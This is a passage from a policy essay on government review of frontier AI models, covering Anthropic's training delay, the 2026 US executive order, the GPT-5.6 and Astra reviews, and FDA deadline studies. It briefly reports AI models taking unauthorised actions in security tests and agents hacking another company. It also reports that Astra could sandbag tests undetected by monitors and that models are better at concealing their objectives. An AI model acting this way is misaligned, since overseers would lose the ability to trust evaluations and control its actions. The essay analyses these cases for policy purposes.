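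A lead of a given length also matters more when progress is faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to an Associated Press report published by ABC News, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it used to make in three months.

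A US law would not slow Chinese developers, so a single 60-day delay would use up a sixth to a third of a US lead of six to 12 months. If US companies trained three models a year and lost 60 days on each, the lead would be gone in one to two years. If they submitted each plan while the previous model was still training, they would lose the 60 days only once.

### Anthropic postpones a training run

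Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after an initial public offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. This is the clearest case so far of a leading developer choosing to delay a frontier run.

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation of models than it had at the time. Alignment means getting a model to act as people intend. The security work was mainly to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. He said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

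Incidents had prompted earlier pauses. In July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had taken unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company then stopped some of the riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. This kind of post-training rewards a model for good results. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after its agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

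For the November delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It had already moved dozens from the same teams in recent months. Gangwar reports that the company has fixed over 18,000 security flaws in its own systems and built tightly restricted clusters to make its models harder to steal.

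Smaller-scale research has continued, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. This research needs chips too, so the cluster has probably not stood idle. Anthropic has also limited internal use of one frontier model until it has done more testing. Reports differ on whether the company is still holding back new models from the public. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a current pause on general release, while Rojas describes one that lasted until Anthropic had improved its filters against misuse.

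Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. After the summer incidents, each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work. The test for starting pretraining seems looser, since it depends on whether the company is satisfied.

Some readers suspected that the delay was not real. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause because it would be so egregious. Outsiders would need the original schedule to know for sure, but moving more than 100 specialists to other work would take a lot of effort just to disguise a normal gap between runs.

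Semblen's *Anthropic delays training of next AI model* summarizes the press coverage, including other critics who thought the company had offered too little. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a ban on superintelligent AI. Andrew Yoon of CivAI said Amodei's proposed waiting periods before new models could help build their successors were "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI said Anthropic's own lobbying had undermined AI regulation. Germany's digital minister had the opposite worry, that Europe was still catching up and should not be disadvantaged by a slowdown.

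The episode is some evidence that a leading developer can tolerate a delay almost as long as a 60-day review. But Anthropic chose when the delay would start, what standard it had to meet and who would judge the result, and it could change its mind at any time. An outside review would take away most of that control. Anthropic also stopped before it had spent anything on the main run, so its choice is weak evidence of how it would react if a regulator refused to approve a finished model.

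### What investors were told, and how they reacted

Anthropic's shares, which had sold for $83 in the offering, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement to close at $106.45. Its market value grew by $190 billion to $1.42 trillion, according to 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, a South Korean market report.

The shares had already gained 10.98% on the previous trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026), so their rise does not show that investors rewarded the delay. The two gains imply a starting price of about $82.80, just below the offering price, and well over a third of the two-day rise came before anyone outside the company had read Amodei's essay. The South Korean report mentions bargain hunting and greater trust in the company as possible causes.

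Other news that day included a Reuters report that Anthropic had found a weakness in encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Shares in the security companies Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks rose by more than 10%, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose by 7.4%.

The cost of the delay was probably too small to see in the share price. Using the earlier assumption about sales, six weeks would cost about $930 million, less than a tenth of 1% of what Anthropic was worth before the announcement. Adding the $4 billion from lost customers would bring the total to about 0.4%. Nobody could have detected an effect that small on a day when the price moved by 16%, so although investors did not panic, we cannot tell from the price whether the delay bothered them.

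Anthropic's prospectus, published in October, warned investors more about danger than about delay. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) counts about 94 pages of risks in the roughly 300-page filing. Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic accident. It also acknowledged that it might become less able to measure how well its models are aligned, because they have become better at concealing their objectives.

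These warnings carry more weight than a speech or an essay because a company can be liable for what it tells prospective investors. But shareholders cannot learn from a warning about catastrophe how long the company would hold back a profitable model to prevent one. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not pace its development alone and that it was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Five weeks later, Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks on its own. It may have considered that too short to count as pacing, or it may have changed its mind after filing the prospectus.

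In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst named Rolfes said that safety problems could hurt investors through slower deployments, legal liability, tighter regulation and damage to customers' trust. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value Anthropic's shares less highly because it is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against its public mission.

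Anthropic can resist shareholder pressure better than most companies. According to Mowshowitz, its founders will largely control it through a special class of share, and it had $131 billion on hand before the offering. A developer that had to raise money within months would have much more trouble explaining a review of unknown length to investors.

### Less time for testing

A company in a hurry can shorten its own safety tests without anyone's permission. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time its staff and outside testers had for assessing new models from months to days. Testers had spent six months on GPT-4, and one of them said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it.

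That month, METR said it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in "a relatively short time" with only simple supporting software. It expected more effort would have brought out better performance. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

OpenAI's explanation is reasonable for tests with a fixed set of questions, since a computer can run them all in an afternoon. It is less convincing for the search for abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which apparently took two months with GPT-4. A regulator with a short review period would have the same problem as METR, unless it received the model, or earlier versions of it, well before the period began.

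Testing can also slow for reasons unrelated to competition. After the July disclosures, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models because the tests had become a hazard. The pause was sensible, but reviewers who depend on such tests would have had to wait or decide with less evidence.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

AI companies publish policies on which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Some of these policies depend on what competitors do. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

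Anthropic once promised to keep its models' risks acceptable whatever other developers did. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes how the company weakened its pledge to halt new models if they outpaced its safety measures. Anthropic made the change in February 2026, in the third version of its policy.

The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has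 not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic's own plans are close to its recommendations for the industry on some dangers but differ widely on others. It expects to meet its own recommendation on models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For models that could automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it recommends that the industry have security strong enough to resist even well-resourced attackers. Its own plan for such models includes ambitious research into better security, detailed logs of AI development and published risk reports, but Anthropic does not promise to reach the recommended level.

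An appendix adds commitments that depend on competitors. Anthropic aims to follow its recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. If it has a lead, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until the lead is gone. A two-month lead would be just enough to cover a 60-day review.

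OpenAI's 2025 policy applies strong safeguards by default. The company can relax them if a rival's behaviour justifies it, but it has to announce the change. Under Anthropic's policy, the strongest recommendations become commitments only if rivals adopt them too or Anthropic is ahead. OpenAI's approach puts more of the burden on the company that wants to relax its safeguards, but Anthropic is more open about what it will do under pressure.

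Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the new policy contains "no commitments, only statements of intent". He argues that even softly binding promises had been useful because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter. The "no commitments" charge seems slightly too harsh, since Anthropic does commit to publishing risk reports and having outsiders review some of them. But nobody outside the company could use the policy to make it stop a training run.

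Conditional promises also work badly if companies cannot see what their rivals are doing. A company might wrongly believe that a rival had already lowered its standards and use that as a reason to lower its own. An outside reviewer who inspected all of them could correct such mistakes. A domestic review covering all American companies would also stop them from using an unreviewed American rival as an excuse, though they could still point to foreign ones.

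### Ways around a slow review

Pathogen scientists who faced slow reviews disputed the definitions, redesigned projects or used funding that did not trigger review. AI developers would have similar options. They might also take the same steps for ordinary commercial reasons, which would make avoidance hard to prove.

If the law required review only above a certain amount of computation, a company could stay just below it. With a limit of 10²⁶ operations that counted only pretraining, it could stop pretraining at 9 × 10²⁵ and use the saved computation in post-training. Counting all the computation that goes into a model would close that gap, but more efficient training would still let companies build equally capable models below the limit. If the computation needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations now will need about 3.3 × 10²⁵ a year later.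 Regulators could keep lowering the limit, but it would then apply to more small developers. The right level is already in dispute. According to Semblen, the White House adviser David Sacks said Anthropic's draft legislation set a lower threshold than Amodei's essay implied.

A company could also keep extending a model that has already passed review. Anthropic's policy allows a single risk analysis to cover a broad category of models, so not every release needs a new one. That would save much repetitive work, but small changes add up. Suppose a company needs a new review only when a model is at least 25% more capable than the previous version, on whatever scale the regulator uses. Five updates of 20% each would make the model almost two and a half times as capable without triggering a review. The regulator could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it reviewed.

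A company could also avoid a pre-release review by not releasing the model. It would lose sales but could still use the model for its own research, and the risks of theft and internal use would remain. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that models that misbehave in internal use could introduce flaws into its systems or into the training of future models.

Moving abroad would be slower, because a company cannot quickly relocate a large cluster, and its leases and power contracts tie it to particular sites for years. But it could rent capacity in another country or build its next cluster there, and a government that felt its own industry was behind might welcome the investment. A country that controls the supply of advanced chips could make this harder by requiring buyers to accept the same review wherever they use the chips.

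Research exemptions may be the easiest way to avoid review, because so much of what AI companies do is research. The EU's AI Act, for example, generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Such an exemption spares universities and small experiments needless paperwork. But a leading company uses most of its research computing for work other than the final runs of released models, so a broad exemption could cover most of the computing that a regulator wanted to see. A company could call a very large run an experiment and decide only afterwards whether to sell the result.

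A longer review makes all of these routes more tempting. Suppose a company could stay under the threshold by training a slightly weaker model, which would reduce its total revenue over a year by 1%. At Anthropic's level of sales, that would cost about $810 million. Avoiding a 60-day delay would save $1.3 billion, so the company would come out ahead by training the weaker model. Avoiding a 30-day delay would save only about $670 million, so the company would do better to train the stronger model and submit it for review.

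## Government reviews of frontier models in 2026

When the US government first reviewed new frontier models under President Trump's 2026 executive order, companies didn't know how long a review would last or what would trigger it, unlike in the previous section's examples. Officials were still drafting the rules when they asked OpenAI to hold back a model, and they kept the finished rules secret. The reviews seem to have taken weeks rather than years, but they came too late to affect much besides a model's safeguards and release date.

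### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the AI executive order on 2 June. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a new model, and some industry officials wanted 14. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that the White House postponed the signing because of industry concerns about overregulation. The signed version allows up to 30 days, which looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long the tests take.

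*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, covers only models with advanced hacking abilities. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking. Officials must develop a classified set of tests for hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US electronic spying, then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The order avoids using computation as a stand-in for danger, but a company can't tell from the public text whether its model will qualify.

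Companies can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. They can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The partners get early access partly so they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order limits officials' early access to a model to the 30 days before trusted partners get it, so officials may have it for more than 30 days before the public does. The order doesn't require them to reach a decision in that time, or at all, and it doesn't stop a company from releasing its model whatever they conclude. In effect, a model is approved by default when the 30 days end.

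The order's section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model. Just Security, an online law journal, argues that the president could not lawfully have created one, because he cited no existing law that allows it and Congress had not passed a new one.

### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos 5 model. On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different power, imposing export controls that barred foreigners from using either model. In practice, this forced Anthropic to withdraw both. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the decision to national security concerns and a disagreement over a possible jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards.

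The government restricted two Anthropic models after they were fully trained, and one of them, Fable, was already public. This shows that reviewers can refuse a model even after a company has paid to train it, although the spending gives them reasons to be lenient. But the government can lift export controls later, so officials were not asking Anthropic to write off the models.

### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

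OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to release it first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model. No published list showed which parts those were.

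OpenAI agreed. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told staff this was the best way to get the model widely released as soon as possible, according to The Information. The preview began with about 20 partners. Quartz (2026) reports that Altman told employees the government was approving access "customer by customer".

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing unit, ran more tests. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days later than planned. If a new model adds 10% to sales, as in the earlier examples, a 13-day delay would cost a company with Anthropic's revenue about $290 million, minus whatever the preview partners spent.

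The length of the review itself is less clear. OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so the talks lasted more than three weeks. Axios does not report when CAISI received GPT-5.6 or began testing it. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) mentions only that the company had shown officials the models' capabilities before the preview. In these accounts, the government asked for only one change, the limit on early customers.

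More is public about the other testers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report dated the day of the public launch, four private organisations had access from 3 June, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch. In every round of testing, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found jailbreaks, often within hours, that worked on many different forbidden hacking requests. OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

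OpenAI released the model anyway. A reviewer with a veto might have blocked it, though it isn't obvious that this would have been right. OpenAI said GPT-5.6 could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself and was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them. OpenAI also thinks any model is likely to have some jailbreaks of this kind. If so, a reviewer who insisted on none would approve almost nothing, and a useful standard would have to specify how much time and skill an attacker should need. The public doesn't know whether the US government has such a standard.

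### The review of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had already slowed its next major release, GPT-6 Astra, for its own reasons. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its safety policy. It expanded its testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the critical level, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It released the model two days later, starting with a limited set of organisations.

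Altman confirmed that the administration had reviewed Astra and called the review a "productive process" in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." The article does not give dates for the review or mention any changes resulting from it.

If officials started only after they had finished their framework in early August, the review lasted about a month at most. It could then have run alongside the extra testing OpenAI was doing anyway, and added little or nothing to the delay. This may be partly why Altman was so much happier with it than with the GPT-5.6 process.

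### The unpublished framework

The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, the White House announced that it had met the deadline but would not reveal what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Only participating companies would see the details. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the participants.

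The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It remained unpublished on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers, who has access to it and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

A company that knew the exact hacking tests could train its model to do badly on them, and a hostile government could learn from them which abilities worry US officials most. These are good reasons to classify the tests, but not the timetable, the names of the offices in charge or what happens after 30 days. Keeping those secret mainly hurts outsiders, such as a smaller developer that wants to know how much time to allow for a review.

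### US and UK testers

OpenAI lists both CAISI and AISI among the outside evaluators of GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6. Under the order, however, the US government can get a model before any "other trusted partners". RUSI reads this as an exclusive preview. The order does not specify whether an allied government's testers count as partners.

If companies give the US government access first, AISI could have to wait up to 30 days longer than its American counterpart. Suppose a company allows 40 days between finishing a model and launching it. If both institutes start at once, each can use all 40 days. If the US government goes first and takes its full 30 days, AISI gets ten, or the company has to postpone the launch. Less time for AISI would matter, given how many weaknesses it found in GPT-5.6's safeguards. AISI tested that model before its public launch, but the framework did not exist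 then.

### Complaints of delay, weakness and unofficial licensing

OpenAI objected to the GPT-5.6 process on the day the preview began. It wrote that this kind of government access should not become "the long-term default", because such access kept the best tools from users, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted the restriction as a short-term step while working with the administration on a repeatable process.

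Others complained more about unpredictability than about delays. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that the approvals were an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS). He thought the government had dismissed the risks for too long and so had not hired the experts it needed. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the ban on foreign users of Fable 5 "chaotic".

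Critics also think the reviews are too weak. The AI Now Institute argues that, based on press reports, the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety. In June, Gizmodo reported on a White House directive that weakened CAISI, but CAISI was testing GPT-5.6 within weeks.

Several critics call the scheme de facto licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that generally favours new technology, made this argument in *What Should Be Done* (2026) on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. The Center for American Progress makes the same case from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI accepted a restriction it disliked two weeks after the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its models, and the Center for American Progress thinks OpenAI had surely taken note of that.

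A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide when to release their models. This accurately describes the order, but a company that knows the Commerce Department can restrict its model after launch has a strong reason to get officials' agreement first.

OpenAI had less legal protection than a licence applicant, who can usually find out the rules and challenge a refusal in court. The company received a request, which is much harder to challenge. The Center for American Progress therefore wants Congress to provide for disclosure and judicial review whenever the government restricts a model. It also worries that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured competitor release its own.

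### The EU's timetable

The EU's AI Act requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. Since companies plan their computing, many will know before pretraining begins that a model will reach this threshold, and the Commission could hear about it months before American testers see it.

The company doesn't have to wait for an answer, though. Since August 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from the EU market, but the Act sets no deadline for assessing a new model. Early notice gives officials time to prepare, but does not by itself delay a training run or stop a company from spending money on one.

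### Comparison with P3CO

The American reviews of AI models were far quicker than P3CO review. The visible delay to GPT-5.6 was 13 days, whereas the SARS-CoV-2 team spent 29 months on its application. OpenAI had a finished model to test and could send engineers to Washington, while the scientists spent hundreds of hours on paperwork without a template. OpenAI also had the attention of a cabinet secretary, which few companies could have expected if dozens had applied at once.

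It is less certain that the AI reviews were clearer. HHS published its eight criteria, though it never defined the phrase that determined which projects needed review. The threshold for AI models is classified. But the participating companies have seen the framework and discussed it with officials, so they may understand what reviewers want better than the pathogen scientists did, though outsiders understand it less.

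Both systems have been secretive, in different ways. HHS kept its reviewers' names secret but published a short record of each project and its outcome. Much of what the public knows about the GPT-5.6 review comes from OpenAI and anonymous sources, who may have had their own reasons for talking. The evidence is better on when the models came out than on how carefully the government tested them.

### What a late review can change

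OpenAI had already paid for almost all of GPT-5.6's training when the government asked for a staggered release. In the earlier example of a $500 million run, the highest acceptable probability of harm rose from 7.5% before training to 10% afterwards. A government that reviews only finished models always applies the more lenient limit, even if it correctly ignores sunk costs.

Officials can still ask for better safeguards, which cost far less than a frontier training run. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would cost about $1.4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The best jailbreak it found initially succeeded on 10% of hacking tasks, and OpenAI's fixes reduced this to zero. A reviewer could reasonably delay a launch by a couple of weeks for an improvement like that.

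Problems that come from training itself are much harder to fix just before release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra attributes some of the model's better behaviour to changes in its pretraining data. A reviewer who wanted more such changes at that point would have to ask OpenAI to repeat much of the training run.

OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When researchers pushed it to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform on tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. A government test could therefore be falsely reassuring, although OpenAI saw this behaviour mainly when it told the model to hide its abilities. OpenAI monitors Astra for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use software tools, which takes significant computing power. Officials could have asked for a safeguard like that in August, but by then OpenAI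 would have had to return to training to make the model itself easier to monitor.

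## What deadlines and fast tracks did in drug approval and genetic engineering

Four pathogen projects and a few months of AI reviews are too little evidence to show whether deadlines make reviewers careless, but drug approval has a much longer record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had target dates for its reviews since the early 1990s, and researchers can track drugs for years after approval to see which turn out to be dangerous. Genetic engineering offers a different kind of evidence, because US rules have sorted experiments by risk since the 1970s and let many start without anyone's permission.

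### The user-fee law of 1992

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no time limit for deciding on a new drug. Its critics complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about the drugs it rejected. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act was a bargain between the FDA, Congress, drug companies and patient groups. Companies would pay fees, and the FDA would use the money to hire reviewers and accept target dates.

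The FDA aims to decide on 90% of drug applications within set time limits. It has six months for "priority" drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat a disease with no satisfactory therapy. The limit for other drugs was 12 months at first and ten months after 1997. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

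The FDA is not legally required to meet these dates, but missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). If the FDA misses the date for a particular drug, the company keeps waiting, and the FDA has less reason to hurry because that drug can no longer count towards the target.

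Reviewers can also meet the deadline by rejecting a drug, which returns the work to the company, so in principle the deadline doesn't favour approval.

### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn made the best-known case against the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008. They originally reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons, compared with drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. Those figures are not reliable, because FDA officials challenged the data in a letter to the journal and Carpenter's team then published corrected results.

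The 2012 follow-up, by Carpenter and different co-authors, covers a longer period. It first examines when approvals happened, using 1,034 new drugs from 1950 to 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen almost twelvefold. Priority drugs showed no such peak before the deadlines existed. For ordinary drugs, approvals surged in the twelfth month under the original deadline and in the tenth month after the deadline moved there, although the drop afterwards was less clear.

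They then examined the safety of 337 drugs approved after the law took effect. For drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline, compared with other drugs, the odds ratio was 3.27 for a new black-box warning and 6.92 for a safety withdrawal. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 5% of other drugs later received a black-box warning, an odds ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the near-deadline drugs did. The withdrawal figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are so rare. Its standard error implies a range of about 1.5 to 32.

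Carpenter and colleagues suspect the damage happens at the end of the review, when staff settle the label and its warnings. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried they had too little time to debate applications. The inspectors thought the deadlines encouraged staff to rush labels. The FDA also consulted its outside advisory committees less often about drugs that faced a deadline.

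Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli also dispute the follow-up in *Time Enough for Safety*. They report several clear errors in its data and argue that it omits obvious alternative explanations. After they corrected the data and added other variables, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. They could be right about the data even though Lanthier and Nardinelli, who had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, were defending their agency's record.

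Even with perfect data, the comparison would be hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers approve 60 easy drugs early, of which 5% later cause trouble, and 40 difficult ones just before the deadline, of which 15% do. The late approvals look three times as dangerous, even if another six months of review would have made no difference. Carpenter and colleagues tried to rule this out by adjusting for each drug's novelty and priority status. They also compared near-deadline drugs with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992, and got similar results. These checks help, but they can't adjust directly for reviewers' private doubts about a drug, because no dataset records them.

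*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017) gives some independent support. It covers 222 drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety problems, while those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest. A fast review was not a warning sign by itself, and the fast group includes priority drugs approved in their sixth month, right at the deadline. Perhaps reviewers finish quickly when a drug is plainly good, and the safety problems come from hard cases that they settle at the last minute.

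### Rushing without a deadline

Regulators also rush when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected drug approvals from the US, Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. Nearly 19% came in December, more than double the average for other months. Approvals also surged at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the US, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries. These surges don't match the official deadlines, which run from the date of each application. The researchers think officials like to finish pending work before a break.

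Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. Reports are a crude measure because popular drugs attract more of them, but the difference remained after adjusting for the size of the US market. The drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Drugs with an expected decision date in December were also no more dangerous, so companies were not timing their riskiest applications to fall due then. The effect was larger in years when December had a larger share of approvals, which suggests that workload matters.

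Cohen and colleagues also try to explain why hurried officials approve drugs instead of rejecting them. The number of approvals is visible immediately, and the public and politicians treat it as a sign of productivity, but side effects may take years to appear. Companies complain at once when their drugs are rejected, often joined by patients, while few people campaign against an approval.

Researchers estimate that the December rush to approve drugs causes between 1,400 and 9,000 additional deaths a year in the US and EU. For the low figure, they multiplied 77 December approvals by 1,200 adverse event reports per drug, took 20% of the total as the extra reports due to the rush, and counted the 7.6% of those that involve a death. This assumes that the drug caused each reported death, which is often unclear. They also acknowledge that if regulators are normally too cautious, some rushed approvals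 could do more good than harm.

They suggest that a regulator could either cap monthly approvals at twice the recent average or put drugs approved during a rush into a "holding tank" and check them again before they go on sale. The second remedy would delay patients' access by a few weeks but let reviewers reconsider after the deadline has passed.

### More staff or a stricter clock?

The 1992 law brought in money and deadlines together, so the fall in review times doesn't show which one shortened reviews. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) looked at 843 applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews became 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra staff. At that rate, about 420 more staff would account for the whole fall from 33 months to 19. The amount of money mattered much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

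The FDA had already been hiring quickly for about five years before PDUFA took effect, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *PDUFA "has no impact on approval times"* (2003). Mark Fendrick, one of the researchers, concluded, "If you want more rapid assessment of new drugs, hire more people."

Staffing can't explain why approvals bunched in the twelfth month and then in the tenth, though. Most likely, extra reviewers accounted for most of the reduction in review times, and the deadlines determined when within the review an approval came. If so, a regulator could get most of the speed without the last-minute rush by hiring more reviewers and setting no deadlines. But that may be politically difficult. Companies agreed to pay fees because they expected quicker answers, and they might not have agreed if the legislature had offered them no dates.

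The opposite combination, deadlines without enough staff, looks worse. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the agency was still recovering in November from a mass departure of staff the year before. If Cohen and colleagues are right about workload, keeping the same deadlines with fewer reviewers will produce more hurried approvals.

### Lives gained and lost

Faster approval also saves lives, a benefit that studies of withdrawn drugs leave out. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that earlier access to new drugs under the user-fee law saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. They called this an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed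 that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody.

The bound was much less extreme than it sounded, because it relied on reports that doctors, patients and companies chose to send to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. One of the withdrawn drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller on sale from 1999 to 2004 that raised the risk of heart attacks. Voluntary reports suggested that it had caused 1,349 deaths. Graham and colleagues compared patients who took Vioxx with patients on similar painkillers, and estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks in the US. With 44% of them fatal, the lower figure means nearly 39,000 deaths. Philipson and colleagues used a figure of 16.2 years of life lost per death. At that rate, the deaths add up to about 627,000 lost life-years, twice their highest estimate of the life-years gained from the law.

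An FDA official dismissed these deaths as the product of a mathematical model. A better objection is that they count against the user-fee law only if a slower review would have kept Vioxx off the market or given it a stronger warning. Nobody knows whether it would have. But if a slower review had even a 22% chance of preventing all the Vioxx deaths, the expected loss would cancel the low estimate of the law's benefits. A chance of about 50% would cancel the high estimate.

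One wrongly approved drug can do enough harm to cancel the gains from good decisions about dozens of others. Even an accurate count of wrongful approvals is therefore a poor measure of the harm they did.

### Three ways to speed up a drug

The FDA has several expedited routes, and they speed up different things:

| Route | What changes | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| Priority review | The FDA aims to decide in six months instead of ten | The usual evidence |
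| Accelerated approval | The FDA accepts an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour | Proof of real benefit in a later trial |
| Breakthrough therapy | FDA staff give more advice while the company is still developing the drug | The usual evidence, collected more efficiently |

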